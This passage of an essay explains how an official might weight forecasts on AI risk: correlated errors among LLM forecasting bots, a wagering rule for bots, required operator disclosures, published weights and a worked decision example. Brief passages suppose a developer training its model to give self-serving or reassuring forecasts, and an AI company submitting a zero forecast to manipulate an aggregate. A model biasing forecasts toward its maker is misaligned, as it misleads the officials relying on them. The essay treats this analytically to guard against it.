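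Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tried to measure this overlap by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it barely changed when he removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He compared this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research, and concluded that the models act like a single noisy source.

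That conclusion is probably too strong. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so when an unlikely event happens, everyone's error moves in the same direction even if their reasoning had nothing in common. Suppose two forecasters each miss the true probability by about 10 points on events with a 50% chance, and their misses are unrelated. Their errors, as Spiro measures them, would still have a correlation of about 0.96. The formula for the effective number of forecasters uses the correlation between misses from the true probability, so the official shouldn't put 0.77 into it.

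The same data contain a clearer sign of shared bias. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Other studies avoid the problem with outcomes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that models also tend to agree on trading signals when researchers ask them separately and they cannot communicate.

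*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the forecasting company Mantic, measured what each model adds to a combined forecast, using 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus bot tournament. The researchers tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts per question among five models. The best mix took two forecasts from a model that Mantic had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

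Grok 4 was the third most accurate of the five on its own, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could replace the other. The researchers used the same 113 questions to choose the best mix and to measure its performance, and they didn't calculate margins of error, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

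An official who consults several bots therefore needs to know which models they use, because ten bots that rely on similar models may provide only as much information as a few independent forecasts. In Metaculus's spring survey, the ten highest-placed outside operators who replied all said that their final forecasts relied at least partly on GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model.

Human forecasts may not be fully independent of AI forecasters, since de Neufville reports that top human forecasters use AI for research. Spiro looked for signs that models' biases had spread into Metaculus's community forecasts after ChatGPT appeared and found none, but he estimates that his test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he observed.

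### Letting models bet on their own forecasts

An organiser who can't see inside the bots could use their bets to judge how much weight each forecast deserves. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) presents WALLA, a betting rule designed for this purpose. WALLA modifies a rule that Lambert and colleagues proposed in 2008. Under the 2008 rule, a player who expects to beat the average should bet as much as possible and everyone else should bet nothing, so the bets show who expects to do better but not by how much.

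The new rule works as follows:

1. Each model submits a forecast and a wager, *w*.
2. The organiser averages the forecasts, using the wagers as weights.
3. After the outcome, the organiser calculates the model's own score, *s*, and a baseline score, *b*, which depends only on the other models' forecasts and wagers.
4. The model receives *w*(*s* − *b* − *cw*), where *c* is a positive number that the organiser fixes in advance.

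The last term is a charge that grows with the square of the wager, so betting everything no longer pays. If a model expects to beat the baseline by an amount *a*, its expected payout is *aw* − *cw*², which is largest when

*w* = *a*/(2*c*).

The best wager is therefore proportional to the model's expected lead over the baseline. Suppose *c* is 0.01 and the baseline is 0.80. A model that predicts it will score 0.90 should bet 5, one that predicts 0.82 should bet 1, and one that predicts a score below the baseline should bet nothing. If the first model forecasts 4% and the second forecasts 10%, the combined forecast, weighted by their bets, is 5%.

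Honest forecasting is a model's best strategy because its forecast affects only its own score. This holds even if the model revises its forecast after seeing the others, a case the older rule's guarantee didn't cover.

In the experiments, each model learned how much to bet from its past payouts, using its own internal signals about the question. Luo and colleagues tested identical models given different private information, different models given the same information, and different models given different information. They used four question-answering benchmarks, including medical ones, and one forecasting benchmark. WALLA predicted about as well as methods in which a central organiser learns the weights directly. Its advantage is that operators can keep their data and methods private. Most of the evidence comes from questions whose answers were already known, not from live forecasts.

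The design lacks some protections that the older rule had. The organiser may have to add money to the pot, up to a fixed limit. One version allows players to make risk-free profits. The other version prevents this, but in it a rival's improvement no longer always lowers a player's expected payout.

Splitting a bet among several accounts can also become profitable again. The charge on one wager of 10 is 100*c*, but the total charge on two wagers of 5 is only 50*c*. An operator who enters the same model twice can nearly double both its expected profit and its influence on the combined forecast, if the other wagers are large enough that the second copy barely changes the baseline. So the organiser would need to check who owns each bot.

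The rule would be hard to apply directly to the official's question, because nobody would be paid until the end of 2030. Models could learn to bet on shorter-term questions first, but their skill at judging when they have an advantage might not transfer to longer-term ones.

### Can AI systems forecast AI?

FutureEval and ForecastBench cover many subjects, so a bot's high overall score doesn't show that it forecasts AI well. Alexander reports that the best AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, just as the best humans have. The official can't use a bot to correct that error in human forecasts if the bot makes it too.

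Two features of current bots may contribute. A model's training data ends before the most recent advances, so it may treat an older pace of progress as normal. Metaculus also tells all its own bots, in a shared prompt, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible for most subjects but has been poor advice for AI benchmarks in the past two years. Metaculus could test the prompt's effect by comparing the bots' forecasts on AI questions with and without that sentence.

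The official also needs a conditional forecast of how likely a $100 billion attack would be if a sufficiently capable model became available. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts he spoke to believed AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and were preparing a new test.

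To decide whether to buy the extra protection, the official needs to know how much it would reduce the risk. This is a causal question, which is even harder to answer. An ordinary conditional forecast can mislead her because governments might buy protection mainly when they see signs of an attack. Attacks could then be more common where there is more protection, even if it works. The institute is studying causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and see what difference it makes. Good results there would be encouraging, but real cyberattacks are much harder to simulate.

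### When a model forecasts its own maker

AI companies compete on ForecastBench, and many independent bots run on those companies' models. Such a bot might have to forecast whether its model's developer will suffer a serious security failure or miss a release date. The developer has an interest in the answer and also decides how to train the model.

Developers have a conflict of interest when their models forecast AI risk, but the forecasts aren't necessarily biased. A developer might train its model to be reassuring about the company's products, or to emphasise danger to make the company seem responsible. It could also affect the forecasts unintentionally, for example by training the model to avoid alarming statements. Scores on questions about sports and elections wouldn't reveal these effects.

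Researchers could test whether models' forecasts favour their own developers by asking models from several developers the same questions about every developer. Suppose OpenAI's model gives a 10% chance of a serious incident at OpenAI and 20% at Anthropic, while Anthropic's model gives the reverse. At least one model's forecasts are probably biased towards its developer. The comparison would miss a bias common to all the models, such as one arising from developers' shared interest in making AI seem safe enough to sell. To detect that, researchers would have to compare the models' forecasts with outcomes and with forecasts from people outside the industry.

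A bot's operator may trade on its forecasts, and can then profit if a published forecast persuades others to buy what the operator already owns. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a startup founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Stories like this come from winners, and a reader can't tell how many similar systems lost money.

### What an operator should disclose

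An operator could make a bot's record usable by disclosing the following:

| Disclosure | What it would let the official check |
|---|---|
| Operator, its other bots and its financial interests | Whether several bots are one source, and who gains from the forecast |
| Model version and settings, with the date of every change | Which scores belong to the current system, and which other bots share its model |
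| Frozen code and prompts | Whether the system that earned the record is the one making the forecast |
| Full log of forecasts, with times | Whether the operator skipped questions, removed failures or forecast after the answer was known |
| Information sources, including market prices | Whether the forecast adds anything to numbers she already has |

The log has to include the questions that the bot didn't answer. In the spring tournament, a bot called futuresearch had a top-five average score, but it forecast only 51 of the 297 questions and finished 41st. Metaculus ranks bots by their total score partly for this reason. An average on an operator's website might come from a small, favourable selection of questions.

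Forecasts made after an event should not count, even if the operator says the model didn't know the answer. On 27% of Spiro's 568 questions, all three models were correct and more than 95% confident, and he treated those as probably leaked from the training data. *AI Forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters because they relied on questions that had already resolved.

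Operators may not want to publish code that earns them money. They could instead give the forecasting platform a copy and publish the code's cryptographic hash, a short string that would almost certainly be different if anyone altered the code. The platform could also verify the operator's identity privately and publish only which bots have the same owner. But keeping the code unchanged isn't enough if it calls a model over the internet, because the model's developer can update or withdraw the model. The operator also needs to name a fixed version of the model or use a model that it can store itself.

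With these disclosures, a bot's record could become more informative than any person's. In the earlier example, it took about 3,000 questions to tell a 1% forecaster from a 4% one on rare events, far more than most people will ever answer. Some AI entries on ForecastBench already have up to 3,076 resolved market questions. The official could also ask an operator to run the frozen bot on several hundred new questions about cyberattacks, most of which would resolve within months. The results would be available for the official's next decision, though not for this month's.

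## Turning the evidence into weights for an AI risk decision

The official now has reasons to trust some sources more than others, but she still has to turn those reasons into weights. Other people have done this for AI forecasts, so she can look at which weights they chose and why.

### Weights that forecasters have published

Epoch AI reviewed forecasts, mostly from 2022, of when AI would match human abilities or transform the economy. Eight staff members judged how likely each source was to be well calibrated on this question, and Epoch weighted each source by the average of their answers. The sources included Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters chosen mainly for strong results on public platforms, and the analysts Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, who had published their own estimates.

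| Source | Average weight | Range across staff | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 60% |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.40 | 63% |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.47 | 60% |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.25 | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.18 | 40% |

The weights reflect the impressions of Epoch AI's staff, since nobody had scores for forecasts this far ahead. Epoch AI says most of the staff knew and trusted both Samotsvety and Metaculus, and it warns against reading the weights as exact.

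The weights made little difference to the result. Epoch AI took a weighted average of the logarithms of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and got a 57% chance by 2050. Equal weights would have given about 53%. The weights mattered more for a second set of five forecasts, which came from explicit models. One model gave 47% by 2050 and received half the weight, while three others gave 11% or less. The weighted average of all five was 27%, and equal weights would have cut it to about 20%.

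A reader commenting on Epoch's forum summary wished it were easier to tell how independent the sources were and assumed that Metaculus users had already taken the other forecasts into account. If so, some of Cotra's opinion counted twice, once under her name and once through Metaculus.

Eli Lifland, who helped found Samotsvety, argued in 2022 for giving Metaculus little weight on AI. He thought the site rewarded people for making shallow forecasts on many questions, and guessed that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading one long report on AI risk. He also objected that the site combined forecasts from anyone who opened an account. *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions* argues that writers mislead readers when they list Metaculus among expert opinions.

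Defenders of Metaculus pointed to its scores, but these mainly support an aggregate that Metaculus has since retired, which weighted accounts by track record. On 46 resolved AI questions, that aggregate had a better Brier score (0.128) than the community median (0.198). On the 13 questions with forecasts from a year before resolution, the scores were 0.107 and 0.254, so the community median did slightly worse than always answering 50%. But 13 questions are very few, and the gap between the aggregate and the median was much smaller on the 64 questions that Metaculus analysed in 2023.

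Lifland ranked Samotsvety above superforecasters, while admitting that he was biased. In 2022, Samotsvety gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came first. The superforecasters in that year's tournament gave about a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The questions differ, but probably not enough to explain such a gap.

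Both groups had excellent records on other subjects, so those records can't be used to decide which group to believe. Who belonged to each group may explain part of the disagreement. Samotsvety had recruited some forecasters through friends, and several had been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major danger. The combined estimate of the five who had not been heavily involved was 14%. A comment on *Is It So Much to Ask?* suggests that selection affects these forecasts generally, because people interested in existential risk are more likely to take part. An official who uses someone else's weights is also accepting that person's view of whose judgment is good.

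### How institutions handle names

Institutions often publish the names of people on a panel without showing who gave which answer. The Philadelphia Fed lists most members of its economic survey but identifies their forecasts only by code number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) prints its contributors' names and employers. Readers can use such lists to look for conflicts of interest, but not to match a judgment to a person.

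The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel addresses conflicts of interest more directly. It reports medians and quartiles, and Murphy and colleagues compared its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, finding small differences that were rarely statistically significant. The official can therefore learn, without knowing who the respondents are, that people in industry did not answer very differently from the other groups. The group results from Saeri and colleagues' panel could not show this. Because the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people repeatedly, its organisers may also learn which experts respond best to new evidence, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out.

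The European Union asks for forecasts from companies with an obvious stake in the answer. The European Commission describes its code of practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. Those that sign it estimate when they will build a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built, and explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They may use aggregate forecasts made with other companies.

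This is process accountability under a company's own name, and it gives regulators reasoning to examine. But an aggregate estimate could hide one company's unusually early date among its competitors' later ones, so regulators would learn more by also asking for each company's own estimate. Evidence from released models can help them check the reasoning. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the EU's AI Office told companies in July that data on how people use a model can complement the tests done before its release.

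Some governments also take forecasts from the public. The Swedish Defence Research Agency worked with Ukraine to build Glimt, a forecasting platform that anyone in the world can join, whatever their background, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI launches tool for crowd forecasting*. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, writes that Glimt sends the forecasts of 20,000 volunteers to Ukrainian intelligence. He argues that such platforms work because participants can gain influence only by being right repeatedly. Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on Manifold contradicts his claim that these platforms are immune to the manipulation seen on real-money markets. Servan-Schreiber runs a play-money market, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison.

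Officials can compare open crowds without identifying anyone in them. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, Glimt and Metaculus jointly asked their users the same two questions about a ceasefire in Ukraine. If one crowd's answer had been far from the other two, an analyst would have had reason to look for a local bias or an organised group of accounts.

### Testimony and argument

The official can treat a forecast as testimony, believing it because of who made it, or as an argument, believing it because she has examined the reasons behind it and found them convincing. Testimony from an unknown source gives her very little reason to believe the forecast, but the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

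Suppose one of the thirty new accounts had doubted that a $100 billion cyberattack was likely, and had pointed out that the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. A single attack would have to cost nearly five times as much as a year of reported crime. The official doesn't need to know who posted this argument to check the figure and the division, or to decide that the comparison is a poor guide because the FBI total leaves out a lot of damage.

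Many arguments about AI are harder for her to check. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) discusses how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He calls a statement esoteric if the novice can't establish whether it is true, and expert arguments usually include many such statements. The novice can still watch how the experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other answers none, that is some evidence that the first has more expertise, though Goldman warns that a well-coached speaker can look better informed than they are. The Good Judgment Project's test of written reasons supports his warning.

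Goldman lists four other kinds of evidence a novice can use: agreement among experts, their credentials, their interests, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these, because an esoteric statement can become exoteric with time. For example, few people in 2026 can tell whether a forecast about 2030 is right, but anyone can check it in 2031. To illustrate the effect of interests, he cites a study of cancer drug research. It found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The official has a similar reason to be wary of a vendor's forecast, even if the vendor is sincere.

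Agreement is useful only if the sources are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a claim by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the official starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and one account is twice as likely to warn of an attack when one is coming as when none is. Its warning doubles the odds, raising the probability to 18%. A second account that is equally good and judges independently would raise it to 31%. But if the second account copies the first, it is just as likely to repeat a false warning as a true one. The official should then multiply the odds by one, so the probability stays at 18% however many copies appear.

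In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. A copied opinion can be informative if the copier is good at deciding whom to copy. If 200 people with strong records all adopted one engineer's forecast, the official would have a reason to trust the engineer more. New accounts have no history of choosing well, so the objection gives little reason to increase their weight.

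Goldman's advice about interests helps most when only one of two experts is biased. Guerrero asks what to do when every expert may have an interest in misleading the public, or when nobody knows which of them do. AI risk often raises this problem, since the people who know most about the strongest models work for the companies that sell them. The official can ask for facts that an outsider could test, such as what a model did in a security exercise, and give less weight to the insider's overall probability.

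Conditional forecasts also make it easier to separate argument from testimony. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. A reader who thinks rapid progress has become more likely since the survey can move her estimate towards 10% without changing how much she trusts the panel.

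### Two hundred accounts and one decision

The official must next decide whether to buy backup equipment in case an AI-enabled attack blacks out a major city for a week before the end of 2030. The probabilities from her sources, again invented, are 5% from a named panel, 20% from a pseudonymous account with a track record, 8% from a bot, 40% from an insider, and 60% from each of 200 new accounts.

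Buying makes sense if the expected saving exceeds the price. If the equipment costs *C*, an attack would do damage of *L*, and the equipment would prevent a fraction *r* of it, she should buy when the probability is above

*C*/(*rL*).

Suppose an attack would cost $200 million and the equipment would prevent half the damage. At a price of $10 million, the threshold is 10%. At $25 million, it is 25%. A plain average of the forecasts depends heavily on how she counts the new accounts:

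| New accounts count as | Average | Buy if the threshold is 10%? | Buy if it is 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 voices | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Two voices | 32% | Yes | Yes |
| One voice | 27% | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing | 18% | Yes | No |

Two is their effective number if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and one if a single person runs them all.

At the 10% threshold, she should buy the equipment whichever row is right, so she doesn't need to find out who opened the accounts. At the 25% threshold she does need to know, because buying wastes about $7 million on average if the true probability is 18%, and not buying costs her about the same if it is 32%. It would be worth spending a small part of that sum to ask the platform whether the accounts share an owner.

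A plain average also ignores everything she has learned about the other four sources. These weights, measured against one ordinary forecaster, take some of it into account:

| Source | Forecast | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named panel | 5% | 2 | Many experts, but probably with shared errors |
| Pseudonymous account | 20% | 1.3 | Long general record that only partly carries over to AI |
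| Bot | 8% | 1 | Good record, but the model may have changed |
| Insider | 40% | 0.5 | No record, and inside knowledge of only part of the question |
| 200 new accounts together | 60% | 0.1 | No record, and possibly a single owner |

The weighted average is about 14%. The panel's weight assumes the same correlation of 0.5 among its members' errors, and the account's weight comes from the earlier calculation for 237 resolved questions. The other three weights are judgments, and another careful person might choose differently.

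She can test how much that matters by changing the weights. Ignoring the insider lowers the result to 11%, and doubling the panel's weight lowers it to 12%. Doing both lowers it to 9%, so the result stays above a 10% threshold for buying after either change alone, but not after both. The case against buying at a 25% threshold is less sensitive to the weights, because the new accounts would need a combined weight of 1.6 to raise the average to 25%, which is more than she gives the account with a proven record.

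Applied to her original five forecasts of a $100 billion cyberattack, the same weights again give about 14%. She can compare this with a real panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together these imply roughly a 15% chance by 2031. That figure covers other kinds of AI disaster as well as cyberattacks, so anyone who accepts it should give the cyberattack a lower probability. Her 14% is only slightly lower, which suggests that it may be somewhat high.

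### Outsiders and dissenters

The objection that these weights silence people who lack a record or connections has some merit. At a weight of 0.1, the 200 new accounts raise the combined forecast only from 13% to 14%. If one of them belongs to an engineer who has found a weakness in the grid, her forecast has almost no effect.

Experts can also share a blind spot. Goldman notes that a field which excludes certain viewpoints may fail to gather some kinds of evidence, or fail to see why they matter. Checking whether other experts agree won't reveal the problem, because they share it. Judging people by their track records also favours those with free time, since building a record means forecasting hundreds of questions for small prizes, and many knowledgeable people don't have time for that.

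Giving every unknown account a full vote would be a poor remedy, because anyone willing to open 200 accounts could still outvote the engineer. She would do better to describe the weakness so that the official can have someone test it. The official should therefore read unknown sources' reasons even when giving their numbers almost no weight, and set aside some staff time to check the most specific claims. A platform could also let newcomers earn weight faster by offering many short questions about power grids and scoring each person's answers under a lasting pseudonym.

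Medians can also hide disagreement within a panel. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. Publishing the quartiles shows such disagreement without naming anyone. If a quarter of the grid panel had given 25% or more, the official would want to read their reasons before relying on the panel's median of 5%.

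### When precaution becomes a target

The opposite objection is that an official who acts on unverified warnings will attract false ones. A company that sells backup equipment could open the 200 accounts itself. Under the weights above, forecasts of 100% from every account would raise the combined forecast only to 15%. The company could change the decision only if the other sources were already within about two percentage points of the threshold.

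That protection fails for rare disasters that would do enormous damage. Suppose an attack would cause $100 billion in damage, and $100 million of defenses would prevent half of it. The threshold for buying them is only a 0.2% chance of attack. If every established source says 0.1%, she shouldn't buy. But if unknown accounts say 60% and she gives them just 2% of the weight, the average rises to 1.3%, more than six times the threshold. Someone could exploit this by making alarming claims about any large enough catastrophe.

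Averaging the logarithms of the odds, as Epoch AI did for its judgment-based forecasts, would raise the result only to about 0.12%. But a single forecast of exactly zero would make the combined forecast zero, so an AI company that wanted to avoid regulation could manipulate the result by submitting one. The official would need to set a minimum forecast above zero or leave out unverified forecasts.

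She can still act on warnings whose numbers she leaves out. She can let an unverified forecast trigger an inspection, a security test or a request to speak to the source, and require better evidence before she buys anything. This gives an honest insider a chance to show what they know, and a vendor makes no money from an inspection that finds no weakness. False warnings could still waste her inspectors' time, so she should limit how many they follow up and start with claims they can test quickly.
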